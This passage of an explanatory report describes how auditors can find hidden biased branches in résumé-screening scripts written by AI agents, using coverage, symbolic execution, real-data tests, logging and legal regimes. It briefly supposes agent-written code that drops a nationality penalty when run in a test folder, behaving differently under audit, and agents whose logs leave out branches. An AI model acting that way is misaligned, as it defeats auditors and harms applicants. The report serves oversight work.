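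The agreement on the candidate set therefore matters as much as the cryptography. A company might ask to leave out scans, unusual templates or incomplete applications because they are difficult to process or contain personal information. Some of these requests may be reasonable, but granting them removes the records most likely to reach an unexpected branch of the code. The auditor should record each exclusion and find out how many real applicants it affects, so that nobody applies the result to kinds of applications the audit left out.

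## Finding untested branches by reading and exploring the code

An auditor with a copy of the script can look for hidden branches without waiting for a test record to reach one. The auditor can also run the script as often as necessary without showing the company the test records. Engineers have developed several ways to find code that ordinary tests miss, mostly to detect bugs and malicious software. Each helps find some of the three unwanted branches in the accountant script.

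### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a program's branches that a set of tests has run. Tools that measure it record which lines run and whether each condition turns out true or false. Apart from the scoring of experience and qualifications, the accountant script has four conditions:

- the text is empty
- the file has a nationality field
- the nationality is not on the list
- the graduation year is before 1990.

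Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight outcomes to test. The auditor's 200 pairs produce only three of them, because the text is never empty, the nationality field is always missing and the graduation year is never before 1990. Without that field, the script never checks a nationality against the list. The tool would report coverage of 37.5% and mark the lines inside branches A, B and C as never run.

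This check takes minutes, and the auditor doesn't need a theory about where bias might be. Four more pairs would raise coverage to 100%: one pair of scans, one pair with graduation dates of 1985, and two pairs in the template with the nationality field, one with a listed nationality and one with an unlisted one. But if the résumés in each pair differed only in the name, the results within each pair would match.

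Coverage also cannot reveal a fault that has no branch of its own. For example, plain-text résumés would run every line of the version of branch A that has no "if", so the coverage tool would report no untested code.

### Listing every guard

In *guard extraction*, which doesn't depend on test records, the auditor finds each line that changes a score or rejects a file, then works back to the conditions that control it. The accountant script has only a few such conditions.

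| Effect | Full guard |
|---|---|
| Zero experience and rejection | The text is empty |
| Loss of 10 points | The text is not empty, the file has a nationality field, and the nationality is not on the list |
| Loss of 10 points | The text is not empty, and the graduation year is before 1990 |

In a longer script, several routes may lead to the same line. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (Samhi and Bartel, 2021) describes a tool that joins the conditions on every route into one formula and simplifies it. If an instruction runs when *p* and *q* are both true, and also when *q* is true and *p* is false, the formula reduces to *q*.

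*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) uses a similar method to find malicious software packages. To limit noise from harmless code, it cuts a package down to the code around sensitive operations, such as contacting a network, and the conditions that control them. A language model then reviews what is left. In a screening script, the sensitive operations are the lines that alter a score or drop a file, so the remaining code may be only a page or two.

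The auditor's list of guards should include those that a search for the word "if" can miss. A command that drops incomplete rows has a guard, and so does an inner join, a default value of zero or an error handler that skips a file.

FairCoder's scorer looks only for conditions that mention a protected attribute. A full list of guards also includes the rules about empty text and old dates, so it contains branches A and C as well as B.

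### Following an input to the decision

*Data-flow analysis* traces where a value goes inside a program. In one form, called taint analysis, the auditor marks an input as a source, and the tool follows every variable that the program calculates from it. The tool raises an alert if any of them reaches a chosen destination, called a sink.

For branch B, the source is the nationality field and the sink is the score. Nationality determines whether the script subtracts 10 but isn't used in the subtraction itself, so the analysis has to follow conditions as well as calculations. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a tool for Android apps, handles this by making the conditions the sinks.

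The method works well for labelled fields and less well for free text. If the auditor marks the whole résumé as a source, the tool flags all the scoring, because every value in the script comes from the résumé. The auditor instead has to decide which extracted values, such as the name or the graduation year, could indicate a protected attribute, and mark those. The tool would flag branch C if the auditor marked the graduation year as a sign of age, but few auditors would think to mark the length of the text, which branch A depends on.

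The auditor can also mark inputs that have nothing to do with the applicant, such as the folder, the account or today's date. Samhi, Li and colleagues found an app that compares the phone's model with an encrypted word that decrypts to "Emulator". An emulator is a simulated phone, often used for testing. If they match, the app shuts down. Otherwise, it carries out its malicious activity. In the script that drops its nationality penalty inside a test folder, the same analysis would show that the folder name affects the score, even if the auditor had only ever run the script there.

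### Solving for a record that meets the guard

*Symbolic execution* treats a program's inputs as unknowns, like *x* in algebra. The tool follows each route through the program and collects the conditions an input must meet to take that route. It then uses a solver to look for input values that satisfy those conditions.

A record reaches the penalty in branch B only if it has readable text and a nationality field whose value isn't on the list. The solver might return a file with the entry "Turkish". The auditor then makes a second copy with a listed nationality, runs both and sees a difference of 10 points. For branch C, the solver returns a file with a graduation year before 1990, and the auditor can compare it with a copy that has a later year.

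The solver's answer for branch A is empty text, which is correct but not very helpful, because the auditor has to work out that a scan would produce it. Text-extraction software is far too complicated for a solver to work backwards through, so the auditor would normally treat the extracted values as the unknowns. This approach shows what the script does with a date after reading it, but not whether it reads a German or Thai date correctly. The auditor may also need to add conditions, since the solver could otherwise return someone who graduated before being born.

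*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes an encouraging method for finding malicious code in programs that run industrial equipment, such as that in water-treatment plants. The malicious code stays dormant until a trigger occurs, then does something harmful, such as forging a sensor reading. A solver checks whether the program can ever break a stated safety rule. If it can, the solver returns the sequence of inputs that breaks the rule, which is the trigger.

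On a public set of 150 malicious and 150 legitimate programs, the method found 149 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. A later version of the set added loops with harder arithmetic, such as repeatedly multiplying a number by itself, and detection fell to 49% because the solver ran out of time. Screening scripts seldom contain arithmetic like that, but their text handling can also make the solver run out of time.

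The method also finds only code that breaks a stated rule. Dantas and colleagues can prove that a program contains no malicious code of the kinds they model, but they would miss a harmful action of any other kind. For a screening script, the auditor has to supply the rule. The rule "The score must not change when only the nationality changes" would expose branch B but not A or C.

### Testing combinations of features

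A set of tests can run every branch and still miss a bias that depends on two branches together. Suppose the agent had written this:

```
penalty = 0
if nationality is not on the list:
    penalty = 10
if graduation_year is before 1990:
    score = score - penalty
```

The auditor runs one pair with recent dates and swapped nationalities, and another with 1985 dates, listed nationalities and swapped names. Each condition has now been both true and false, so coverage is 100%. The results match within each pair because the penalty applies only to people with both an unlisted nationality and an old degree, and neither pair contains such a person.

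Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty independent conditions have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. *Combinatorial testing* is a compromise in which the tests include every possible pair of feature values, or every triple, at least once. For three features with two values each, four records are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Record | File | Nationality field | Graduation |
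|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | No | Recent |
| 2 | Text | Yes | Before 1990 |
| 3 | Scan | No | Before 1990 |
| 4 | Scan | Yes | Recent |

Covering every pair or triple of values, rather than every combination, saves more records as the number of features grows. Ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six records cover every pair of values and 12 cover every triple. If the auditor makes four different swaps in each record, such as name, sex, nationality and date of birth, that makes 24 or 48 pairs of original and swapped records. Features with more values need more records. With five file formats and four date styles, covering each format with each style takes at least 20 records.

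Record 2 has both a nationality field and an old graduation date. If both features were as rare as in the real folder, 200 randomly generated pairs would probably not include that combination. Swapping the nationality in that record would expose both branch B and the two-part penalty above.

Branch A rejects the scans, records 3 and 4, immediately, so the script never checks their other features. Record 3 is the only one with both an old date and no nationality field, so that combination goes untested. The auditor should check coverage after running the records, then either add readable versions of the rejected files or repeat the tests after someone repairs branch A.

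### Fairness as a comparison of two runs

Engineers can often check a program one run at a time, for example to confirm that it never divides by zero. They can't check that way whether changing an applicant's nationality would change the score, because each run scores the applicant with only one nationality. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) explains that this makes fairness a *hyperproperty*, a property of how several runs relate.

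Security researchers have long studied a property of the same form, called *non-interference*. It requires that changing a program's secret input never changes its public output, so the output reveals nothing about the secret. Teuber and Beckert treat the protected attribute, *g*, as secret and the rest of the record, *u*, as public. Non-interference then means that two runs of a program *P* that differ only in *g* must give the same result. This is the fairness equation behind paired tests, so tools that prove secrecy can also prove fairness in this sense, for every possible record instead of a sample. One way is to join two copies of the script, give both the same record except for the nationality, and use a solver to search for a record that gives different results. With the accountant script, the solver would return a file that reaches branch B. If someone deleted branch B and the solver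 could show that no such record existed, that would prove that changing the nationality alone never changes the script's result.

The rule allows a script to read a protected attribute if the result doesn't depend on it. A script could copy nationality into a column for the personnel department, for instance. Where some difference in treatment is justified, Teuber and Beckert let the auditor define a function *R* that sorts cases into classes. For any two values of the attribute, *g*₁ and *g*₂, they then require equal treatment only within a class:

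*R*(*g*₁, *u*) = *R*(*g*₂, *u*) implies *P*(*g*₁, *u*) = *P*(*g*₂, *u*).

This is useful if the agent meant branch B as a check on the right to work. The auditor can define *R* as whether the applicant may work in the country. Permanent residents may work there whatever their nationality, so nationality must not change their score. Branch B still deducts 10 points if their nationality isn't on the list, so it fails even this more lenient test. The employer and the auditor also have a specific definition of *R* to argue about.

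Teuber and Beckert also measure how strongly an attribute affects the result, using the chance of guessing the attribute correctly from the decision and the rest of the record. Suppose half the applicants have listed nationalities, whatever format they use. A blind guess is right 50% of the time. Branch B reveals the answer in 3% of files, which raises the figure to only 51.5%.

Teuber and Beckert demonstrate their approach with existing tools, including KeY, which proves properties of Java programs with some human help. KeY can prove, for example, that a short loan program based only on credit score satisfies non-interference. An agent's script is more likely to be written in Python and rely on large libraries, so a complete proof would be much harder.

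### Why a proof still passes proxy branches

Even a complete proof of non-interference would not rule out branches A and C. For a script that ignores the protected attribute, a group's rejection rate is

sum over all kinds of record of (share of the group with that kind of record) × (1 if the script rejects it, 0 if not).

Non-interference guarantees that the second factor is the same for every group, but the first can still differ. Branch A treats every scan alike, so it satisfies non-interference with respect to ethnicity. It still rejects 7% of one ethnic group and 3% of the other because one group sends more scans.

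Teuber and Beckert prove that non-interference leads to equal rates if group membership is statistically independent of the rest of the record. That assumption rules out proxies by definition. They later drop the assumption by adding a causal model of how the group influences the other inputs and analysing it together with the program. For branch A, the model would have to include how often each group sends scans, which isn't in the code.

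### False alarms from trigger detectors

Researchers have tried to automate the search for suspicious conditions in mobile apps that could trigger *logic bombs*. These are pieces of malicious code that run only under specific circumstances, often on a certain date, in a certain place or after a text message arrives. An app can contain thousands of conditions, most of them harmless.

An earlier detector, TriggerScope, had a reported false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Samhi and Bartel built their own version from its published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They checked the flagged apps against VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and about 70% had no detections. If those are counted as false positives, the tool wrongly flagged at least 17.2% of the apps it analysed.

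A reimplementation of TriggerScope could reach a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3%, but only by ignoring a great deal, for example by dropping more than 90% of the operations it treated as sensitive. It then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps, compared with 45.7% before. TriggerScope's developers saw no significant problem with the reimplementation's design.

About 98% of the triggers the tool flagged involved time, which harmless apps check constantly. Screening scripts also compare dates throughout, to calculate experience and find gaps. A tool that flagged every date comparison would flag branch C, but an auditor might not notice it among the rest.

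Difuzer reduces the number of alerts by learning what conditions look like in ordinary apps and flagging unusual ones. By the researchers' definition, 99.02% of the operations it flagged were suspicious and hidden, but only 29.7% of those were logic bombs. What counts as suspicious depends on the app's purpose. A navigation app has good reason to read the phone's location, but a calculator doesn't. Similarly, a nationality check may be reasonable in a script that arranges visas but needs explaining in one that ranks accountants.

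False alarms matter less for a short script, because one person can review every condition. If a script has 80 conditions and each takes two minutes, the review takes under three hours. But if an agent writes a new script for each of 200 vacancies, reviewing them all takes more than 500 hours. Automatic tools can then help the reviewer decide what to read first. Samhi and Bartel used their tool this way on 200 apps and found the malicious code, where there was any, in less than two minutes on average.

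### Language models as reviewers

An auditor could instead ask a language model to read the script. In *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) tested four models on 784 short Python functions written by other models. Two of the researchers labelled the types of bias in each function, and the models tried to identify them. Averaged over three runs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 97.7% of the biases, and 85.8% of those it reported were correct.

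The results were very different for proxy bias. Gemini found one of the five cases, and only about one in 38 of its reports of proxy bias was correct. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the researchers' explanation is convincing. Recognising a proxy often requires knowledge that isn't in the code. A model reading branch A can see that scans score zero, but not who sends them. The reviewer in the Fairness Monitor Agent, which looks for conditions that use a forbidden attribute, would have the same difficulty.

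The high overall scores probably overstate the model's accuracy too. Every function in the test set contained at least one bias, usually an obvious one such as a name like "find_superficial_people", so the study doesn't show how often Gemini would wrongly flag a clean script. The researchers also refined their instructions on 600 of the same 784 functions. In its explanations, the model sometimes attributed motives to the programmer that nothing in the code supported, so the explanations aren't reliable evidence of intent.

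Research on malicious software also suggests that models are better at noticing a problem than at locating it. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports that, under the best settings, the average F1 score was 0.91 for detecting malicious packages but 0.52 for identifying the specific signs. Only 0.3% of the responses that tried to identify the signs got the complete set right. An auditor of a screening script needs to know which line is at fault, because a general warning of possible bias doesn't show what to repair.

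A more promising approach is for the auditor to go through the list of guards one at a time, asking a model what each guard does, what kind of file would meet it and whether the job description justifies it. The auditor can then check the answer by running a record that meets the guard. No published test seems to have measured how well this works on screening scripts, and models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro may do better.

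### Decisions made outside the script

Part of the decision may be stored outside the script. Branch B compares nationalities with a list, and the agent could have put that list in a separate file. Anyone could then change who loses 10 points by editing the file, without touching the code. The auditor therefore needs every file that the script reads.

Dantas and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier tools, which left reusable blocks out of their analysis. The malicious code was inside those blocks, so the tools could not tell a malicious program from a legitimate one. An auditor who reads only the main file of a screening script could miss a penalty in a module the script loads.

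Some scripts send the résumé to a language model and use the score that comes back:

```
score = ask_model("Rate this accountant from 0 to 100", text)
```

This line has no guard, so a single résumé gives 100% coverage. Data-flow analysis can show that the model receives the whole text, including the name, but not what the model does with it. The auditor has to go back to paired tests, and may need to repeat each pair because the model's answers can vary. The same applies to a statistical model trained on past hiring decisions, except that it usually gives the same answer each time.

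### The pymetrics audit

In 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited a hiring system of this second kind, made by the company pymetrics, and had access to its source code. Applicants play 12 short games, and a statistical model compares their results with those of an employer's best staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes what the auditors received and what they checked.

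Pymetrics provided internal documents and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with notes. One was the blank template its staff used for each new client. The other seven came from completed projects, and one of those came with the data used to build and test the model. The auditors worked on a computer that pymetrics set up and didn't tell the company which tests they planned. The company paid the university before seeing the findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish them.

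They asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Does the model use race or sex as an input?
3. Could corrupted or deliberately biased data get a model past the fairness test?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release an unfair model?
5. Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the test?

The auditors answered the first two questions mainly by reading the code. It calculated the rule correctly, and neither demographic data nor an obvious proxy such as a postcode went into training. For the third, they invented malicious data and tried to trick the system into producing a biased model that passed the fairness test. They failed because every route through the notebook led to that test. This is guard extraction in reverse, since they were looking for a route that avoided a check.

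Reading the code also revealed a weakness that no test of the finished model would have shown. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading a model without running the fairness test. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The fifth question is closest to the problem of branch A. The system filled in a player's missing results with the median. The auditors found that missing results were more common in some groups than in others, but that the method of filling them in made little difference to the fairness test. They did not focus on another rule that by default removed players who had missed more than two games. That rule could be a proxy branch if a company applied it to real applicants.

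The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within an agreed scope. They had promised not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations such as race and sex together, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors also published their own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without the section on model training, which the company had asked them to remove.

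The completed notebooks all used consistent code, except for one that a client had heavily customised, so checking the code once covered many employers. If an agent writes a new script for each vacancy, each script needs its own check. The auditors also had to assume that pymetrics really used the code they received. They watched an employee train and release a model, which supported that assumption, but they could not vouch for later versions.

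## Testing on real applications and checking the deployed version

An auditor can tell from the accountant script that branch A rejects scans, but not how many people send scans or who they are. The employer's own applications hold that information. They also include formats, dates and names that an auditor might not think to invent, so testing on them can change an audit's result.

### How realistic detail changed one audit

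Karvonen and Marks provide the clearest evidence that realism matters, although they tested language models that judge résumés directly. They took 120 real résumés from people in information technology, dropped nine very long ones, and varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They then asked each model whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

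In the simple version, the gaps between Black and White applicants were about two percentage points or less. The realistic version added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning before the answer removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top-10% test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.

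Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it.

No published study seems to have repeated this test on models from 2026. The closest is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same set of résumés, paired with job descriptions, to seven models from 2025. It found gaps of about three to five points, again in favour of women and Black applicants. It counted only biases that the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning, so its list of biases is incomplete.

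Gao and colleagues tested newer models, released up to April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. Among the other models from 2024 onwards, the significant racial gaps all favoured Black applicants, by up to three points. But the prompt gave only the firm, job title, location and date. It didn't describe the company's culture or include an instruction to be selective. Finding no significant gap under those conditions doesn't rule out a gap like the ones Karvonen and Marks found, since their models also looked fair before they added the extra context.

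Real documents can change a finished script's scores, but the company's careers page can't, because the script never reads it. Even language models handle real documents differently from synthetic ones, as Castleman and colleagues found when they switched from synthetic résumés to anonymised real ones from a Reddit forum. The share of pairs in which a model chose the better-qualified candidate fell by nine percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 70B's share fell from 72% to 43%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed. With a script, the auditor can see why results differ by checking which branches the real files reach.

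### Swapping details inside real files

A random sample of 200 applications from the accountant folder would contain about ten scans, six files with a nationality field and eight with old graduation dates. The auditor would get them without having thought of any of those features. To run a swap test on real files, the auditor can take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample, then add extra files from each rare format.
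2. Find every place where the attribute appears. A name may also be in the email address, the file name and the document's hidden properties.
3. Open each file in the editing software and save a control copy without changing anything. Check that the script gives it the same score as the original.
4. Use the same software to make a swapped copy in the same format.
5. Run both copies, and compare the scores and the branches that ran.

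The control copy matters because saving a file can alter more than the auditor intended. Some PDF editors rearrange text or add readable text to a scan. Branch A would then run on the original but on neither edited copy, so the audit would miss it again.

A second control is to replace a name with another from the same group. Seshadri and colleagues included such swaps because any new name can change a ranking. If a script gives different scores to two names associated with White women, the cause may be spelling or length. That is still a fault, but the auditor should not report it as evidence about race without further tests.

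Some attributes are hard to change convincingly. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model edit applications, it once gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Such a mismatch might distract a model that reads the whole page. It affects a script less, because a script uses only the values it extracts, unless the script checks whether those values fit together.

An auditor cannot change an applicant's age without changing something else in the application. If the auditor changes the birth year from 1990 to 1960 but leaves the degree in 2012, the applicant appears to have graduated at 52. Moving the degree back 30 years creates a long gap before the first job, and moving the jobs back as well makes all the experience old. The auditor therefore has to try several versions and report which dates each one changed.

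Scans take the most work, because the auditor has to alter an image or print a corrected page and scan it again. Changing the text after the script has extracted it is quicker and tests the scoring rules on thousands of real records, but it skips the file-reading step, where branch A goes wrong. An auditor can use the quicker method on the whole folder and edit a few dozen original files by hand.

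Automatic editing helps an auditor decide what to swap. Arcuschin and colleagues' program read 30 sample applications for each task and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. One was fluency in Spanish, which raised the acceptance rate of one model, QwQ-32B, by four points. A second language model rejected edits that changed more than the chosen attribute. An auditor could draft a list of attributes the same way, then edit the applications without changing their format.

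### Comparing groups branch by branch

Swaps in real files still won't show whether one group sends more scans. To check this, the auditor runs the script on a complete set of past applications, records which branches each file reaches, and compares the groups. The set must include everyone the employer rejected. If the employer kept only the successful applications, the people branch A turned away will be missing.

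As in the accountant folder, overall selection rates can hide a rare branch. In another set of 10,000 applications, 8,000 come from group X and 2,000 from group Y. Scans make up 4% of X's files and 9% of Y's. The script rejects every scan and shortlists 20% of the readable files in each group.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Scanned files, all rejected | 320 (4%) | 180 (9%) |
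| Readable files | 7,680 | 1,820 |
| Shortlisted | 1,536 | 364 |
| Overall selection rate | 19.2% | 18.2% |

The lower rate is 0.95 of the higher one, so the script passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejected 500 people without reading their applications, and members of group Y were more than twice as likely to be among them.

The ratio would be the same if the employer shortlisted 5% or 50% of the readable files. If *s* is the share of a group's files that are scans and *r* is the share of readable files that the script shortlists, the group's selection rate is (1 − *s*) × *r*. Dividing one group's rate by the other's cancels *r*:

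ratio = (1 − 0.09) ÷ (1 − 0.04) = 0.948.

If 4% of group X's applications are scans, more than 23% of group Y's would have to be scans before the script failed the four-fifths rule. A significance test on the overall rates would not help either, because their difference of one percentage point is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The difference between the groups' scan shares, 4% and 9%, is about nine standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

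For each branch, the auditor needs to measure what share of each group reaches it and what happens to them there. The problem in branch A shows up in the shares, because the branch rejects everyone who reaches it, in both groups. The outcomes are more informative for branch B, because its penalty depends on nationality.

Testing many branches also produces false alarms. If a script has 80 branches that affect both groups equally, testing each one at the usual 5% level will flag about four by chance. Yashwant and colleagues use a standard correction for this when they apply nine fairness measures to several kinds of résumé. In their demonstration, the measures disagreed. Changes in score and shortlist membership stayed within tolerance, but changes in rank triggered a borderline warning.

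Correcting for false alarms makes small effects harder to detect, and some branches affect very few people. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used nearly a million generated résumé summaries to find rare effects that a smaller study might miss. Rare effects are easier to check in a script, because if only six people reached a branch, an auditor can read all six applications and the code that handled them.

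Past applications also have gaps. They don't include people who gave up because the website refused their file, and they can't contain formats that came into use after they were submitted. The auditor should still include invented records for cases that could occur but haven't yet.

### Privacy and missing demographic data

Real applications contain addresses, work histories and sometimes health details, so an employer may not want to share them. Seshadri and colleagues dealt with this by masking the identifying details in the résumés they collected and using the masked résumés as examples for synthetic ones. That let them plan to publish the data, but synthetic résumés would be a poor way to audit a script, because the text files would not include the scans.

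Masking alone can also change which branches run. If the masking software replaces a full name with the word "PERSON", a script that expects a first and last name may skip the file. If the software removes the graduation date, branch C has nothing to read. The employer can run the script on the masked and original versions of every file and tell the auditor how many files ran through different branches.

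It is often better to bring the auditor to the data, as pymetrics did when it set up a computer for its auditors. The auditor can examine individual files there and take away only counts. Even counts need care, because a table showing that one Asian woman over 60 reached a certain branch of the code may identify her.

Many employers know the race of only some of their applicants, or of none. They can ask for it in a voluntary survey and store the answers separately from the applications, linked by a code that recruiters can't use. People who decline may differ from those who answer, so the auditor should report the screening results for both groups.

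Estimating a person's group from their name is easier, but errors make the groups look more alike. If the method put 10% of each group in the example above into the wrong one, the scan rates would appear to be 4.1% and 7.5% instead of 4% and 9%. The method also requires a name, and the script could not read one from the scans. Unless the names come from somewhere else, such as the emails the files were attached to, the estimate will leave out the people whom branch A rejected.

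### Logging the branch that decided each case

An audit of past applications describes the files that have already arrived. To follow what happens afterwards, the employer can log every live decision and the branches behind it. An entry for a scanned application might look like this:

```
application:       04817
file fingerprint:  9c1e...
script version:    a37f...
run date:          2026-10-02
text extracted:    0 characters
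branches run:      A (text is empty)
result:            reject, decided by branch A
```

The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its fingerprint changes too.

For branches that deduct points, the log also needs to include the score before and after the deduction and the shortlist cut-off, to show whether the deduction kept the applicant off the shortlist.

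Some rejections never appear in the log. A command that drops incomplete rows removes those applicants before the script logs them, and a crash can do the same. A simple check is to compare the number of applications going in with the number of decisions coming out. If 10,000 go in and 9,940 come out, somebody has to find the missing 60. A separate coverage tool is also a safer record of which branches ran than log messages written by the agent, because the agent may have left some branches out.

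The employer can then watch for changes. If 5% of files were scans during the audit and 15% are scans this month, perhaps because a new recruitment agency sends paper forms, branch A now rejects three times the share of applicants it did before. The employer can set an alert for such an increase without knowing anyone's race or sex.

As a stronger safeguard, the system can use the logs to hold any application that reaches a branch the audit never ran and send it to a person, so that nobody loses a job because of unchecked code. In the accountant example, the original audit ran none of the three unwanted branches, so the system would hold 1,200 of the 10,000 files. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 60 hours. The system will hold fewer files as the auditor tests more branches and the employer repairs more of them.

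### Showing that the audited script is the one in use

This work is wasted if the employer uses a different script. In the simplest check, the auditor hashes the script at the end of the audit, and the employer compares the result with the hash of the script on its own system. A mismatch means somebody has changed the code, though perhaps only a comment.

The hash has to cover more than the main file. Lists may be stored separately, and branch A depends on the software that extracts text. An update to that software could make some scans readable, or some ordinary PDFs unreadable, without changing the script. The auditor can hash the whole package, including lists, settings and libraries. If the script sends résumés to an outside company's language model, the employer can't hash the model and can only record the version that the company reports.

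A controlled release process stops changes from reaching applicants unnoticed. The release system runs only code whose hash is on an approved list. Only the auditor, or an employee who didn't write the code, can add a hash to the list. This would have closed the gap in the pymetrics software, which let employees upload untested models. When an agent writes a new script for each job, the system would block every new script until somebody had tested it.

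A matching hash shows that the employer has the audited script, but not that the employer used it to make decisions. To check that, the auditor can take applications that the employer processed after the audit, run the audited script on the original application files and compare the results with the logged decisions. If the employer had used a version that gave different results for 3% of applications, rerunning 100 random ones would reveal at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. Since the script takes little computing time, the auditor can usually rerun every application.

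The replay must use the same conditions as the original run. A script that checks the current date may give a different answer next month, and one that removes duplicates may depend on the order of the files. The log should therefore record the date, the file order and any random numbers. A shortlist also depends on everyone who applied for the job, so the auditor should replay all the applications for a vacancy together.

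An employer could defeat the replay by running the audited script afterwards and writing its results into the log. The employer can rule this out by sending the auditor a hash of the log every day, before it knows which decisions the auditor will choose to replay. The auditor can also compare the log with the replies that applicants received.

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a particular program produced a particular result, and an outsider can check the proof without seeing the program. The company first commits to the program, much as it would by publishing a hash, and then supplies a proof with each decision. Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the program, and a proof that the accountant script rejected a scan would not show that the rejection was fair. Such proofs are most useful when a company refuses to show anyone its code. An auditor who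 can obtain a copy of the script can get most of the same assurance from a replay.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The detailed requirements are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

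The rule normally requires an audit to use historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use. An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why test data was used and where it came from. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of sufficient data may not use test data.

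The exception is broad, however. In its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department offers test data as an option for employers that don't collect demographic information. The department sets no requirements for the test data and lets the auditor judge whether the historical data are sufficient. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may also rely on test data. If each script that an agent writes counts as a new tool, an employer that uses a new script for every vacancy might never need to test on real applications.

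The 200 pairs of plain-text résumés from the accountant audit could supply the numbers for a legal audit, provided the names covered the required groups. The auditor has to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Every ratio would be 1.00 because every pair matched.

An audit on historical data could miss these branches too. It must compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not look for branch C's effect on older people or branch B's effect on foreign citizens. It could detect branch A, but only if the auditor knows the race of the people who sent scans. Suppose that in the example with groups X and Y, all 500 people who sent scans applied by email and never saw the form that asks about race and sex. The rule puts them in an "unknown" category and leaves them out of the selection rates, so both groups have a rate of 20% and the ratio is 1.00. The employer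 must publish the number of unknown applicants, but not how many of them the tool rejected. The department also forbids auditors to infer the missing race or sex.

The rule also lets several employers pool their data, even if they used the tool for different jobs, so a rare branch that affects one employer's applicants may not show up in the average. An audit is valid for a year from its date, and the rule does not mention changes to the code. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

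The law may not cover scripts like these. It applies to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their importance to improve accuracy. An agent chooses the inputs and the points for each, but it may never measure whether its choices are accurate. An employer could argue that the script is just a list of fixed rules.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list problems with complaint handling, record-keeping and the review of employers' bias audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the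 comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

Part of the difficulty is that the department relies on employers to come forward. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A script written by an agent is easy to overlook because a recruiter can have one made in an afternoon without buying hiring software. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce its rules in general more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

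Illinois, by contrast, has banned the use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state also bans using postcodes as a substitute for a protected attribute. A rule about effects can cover a proxy branch like branch A, but someone still has to find the branch.

### Logs and monitoring under the EU AI Act

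The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring the kind of record described above. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

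The Act also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates and tell the provider about risks, and the provider to collect and analyse information about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. An employer whose own agent writes the script would probably be both deployer and provider, since the Act counts a company as the provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name.

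These duties are not yet in force for hiring systems. The EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

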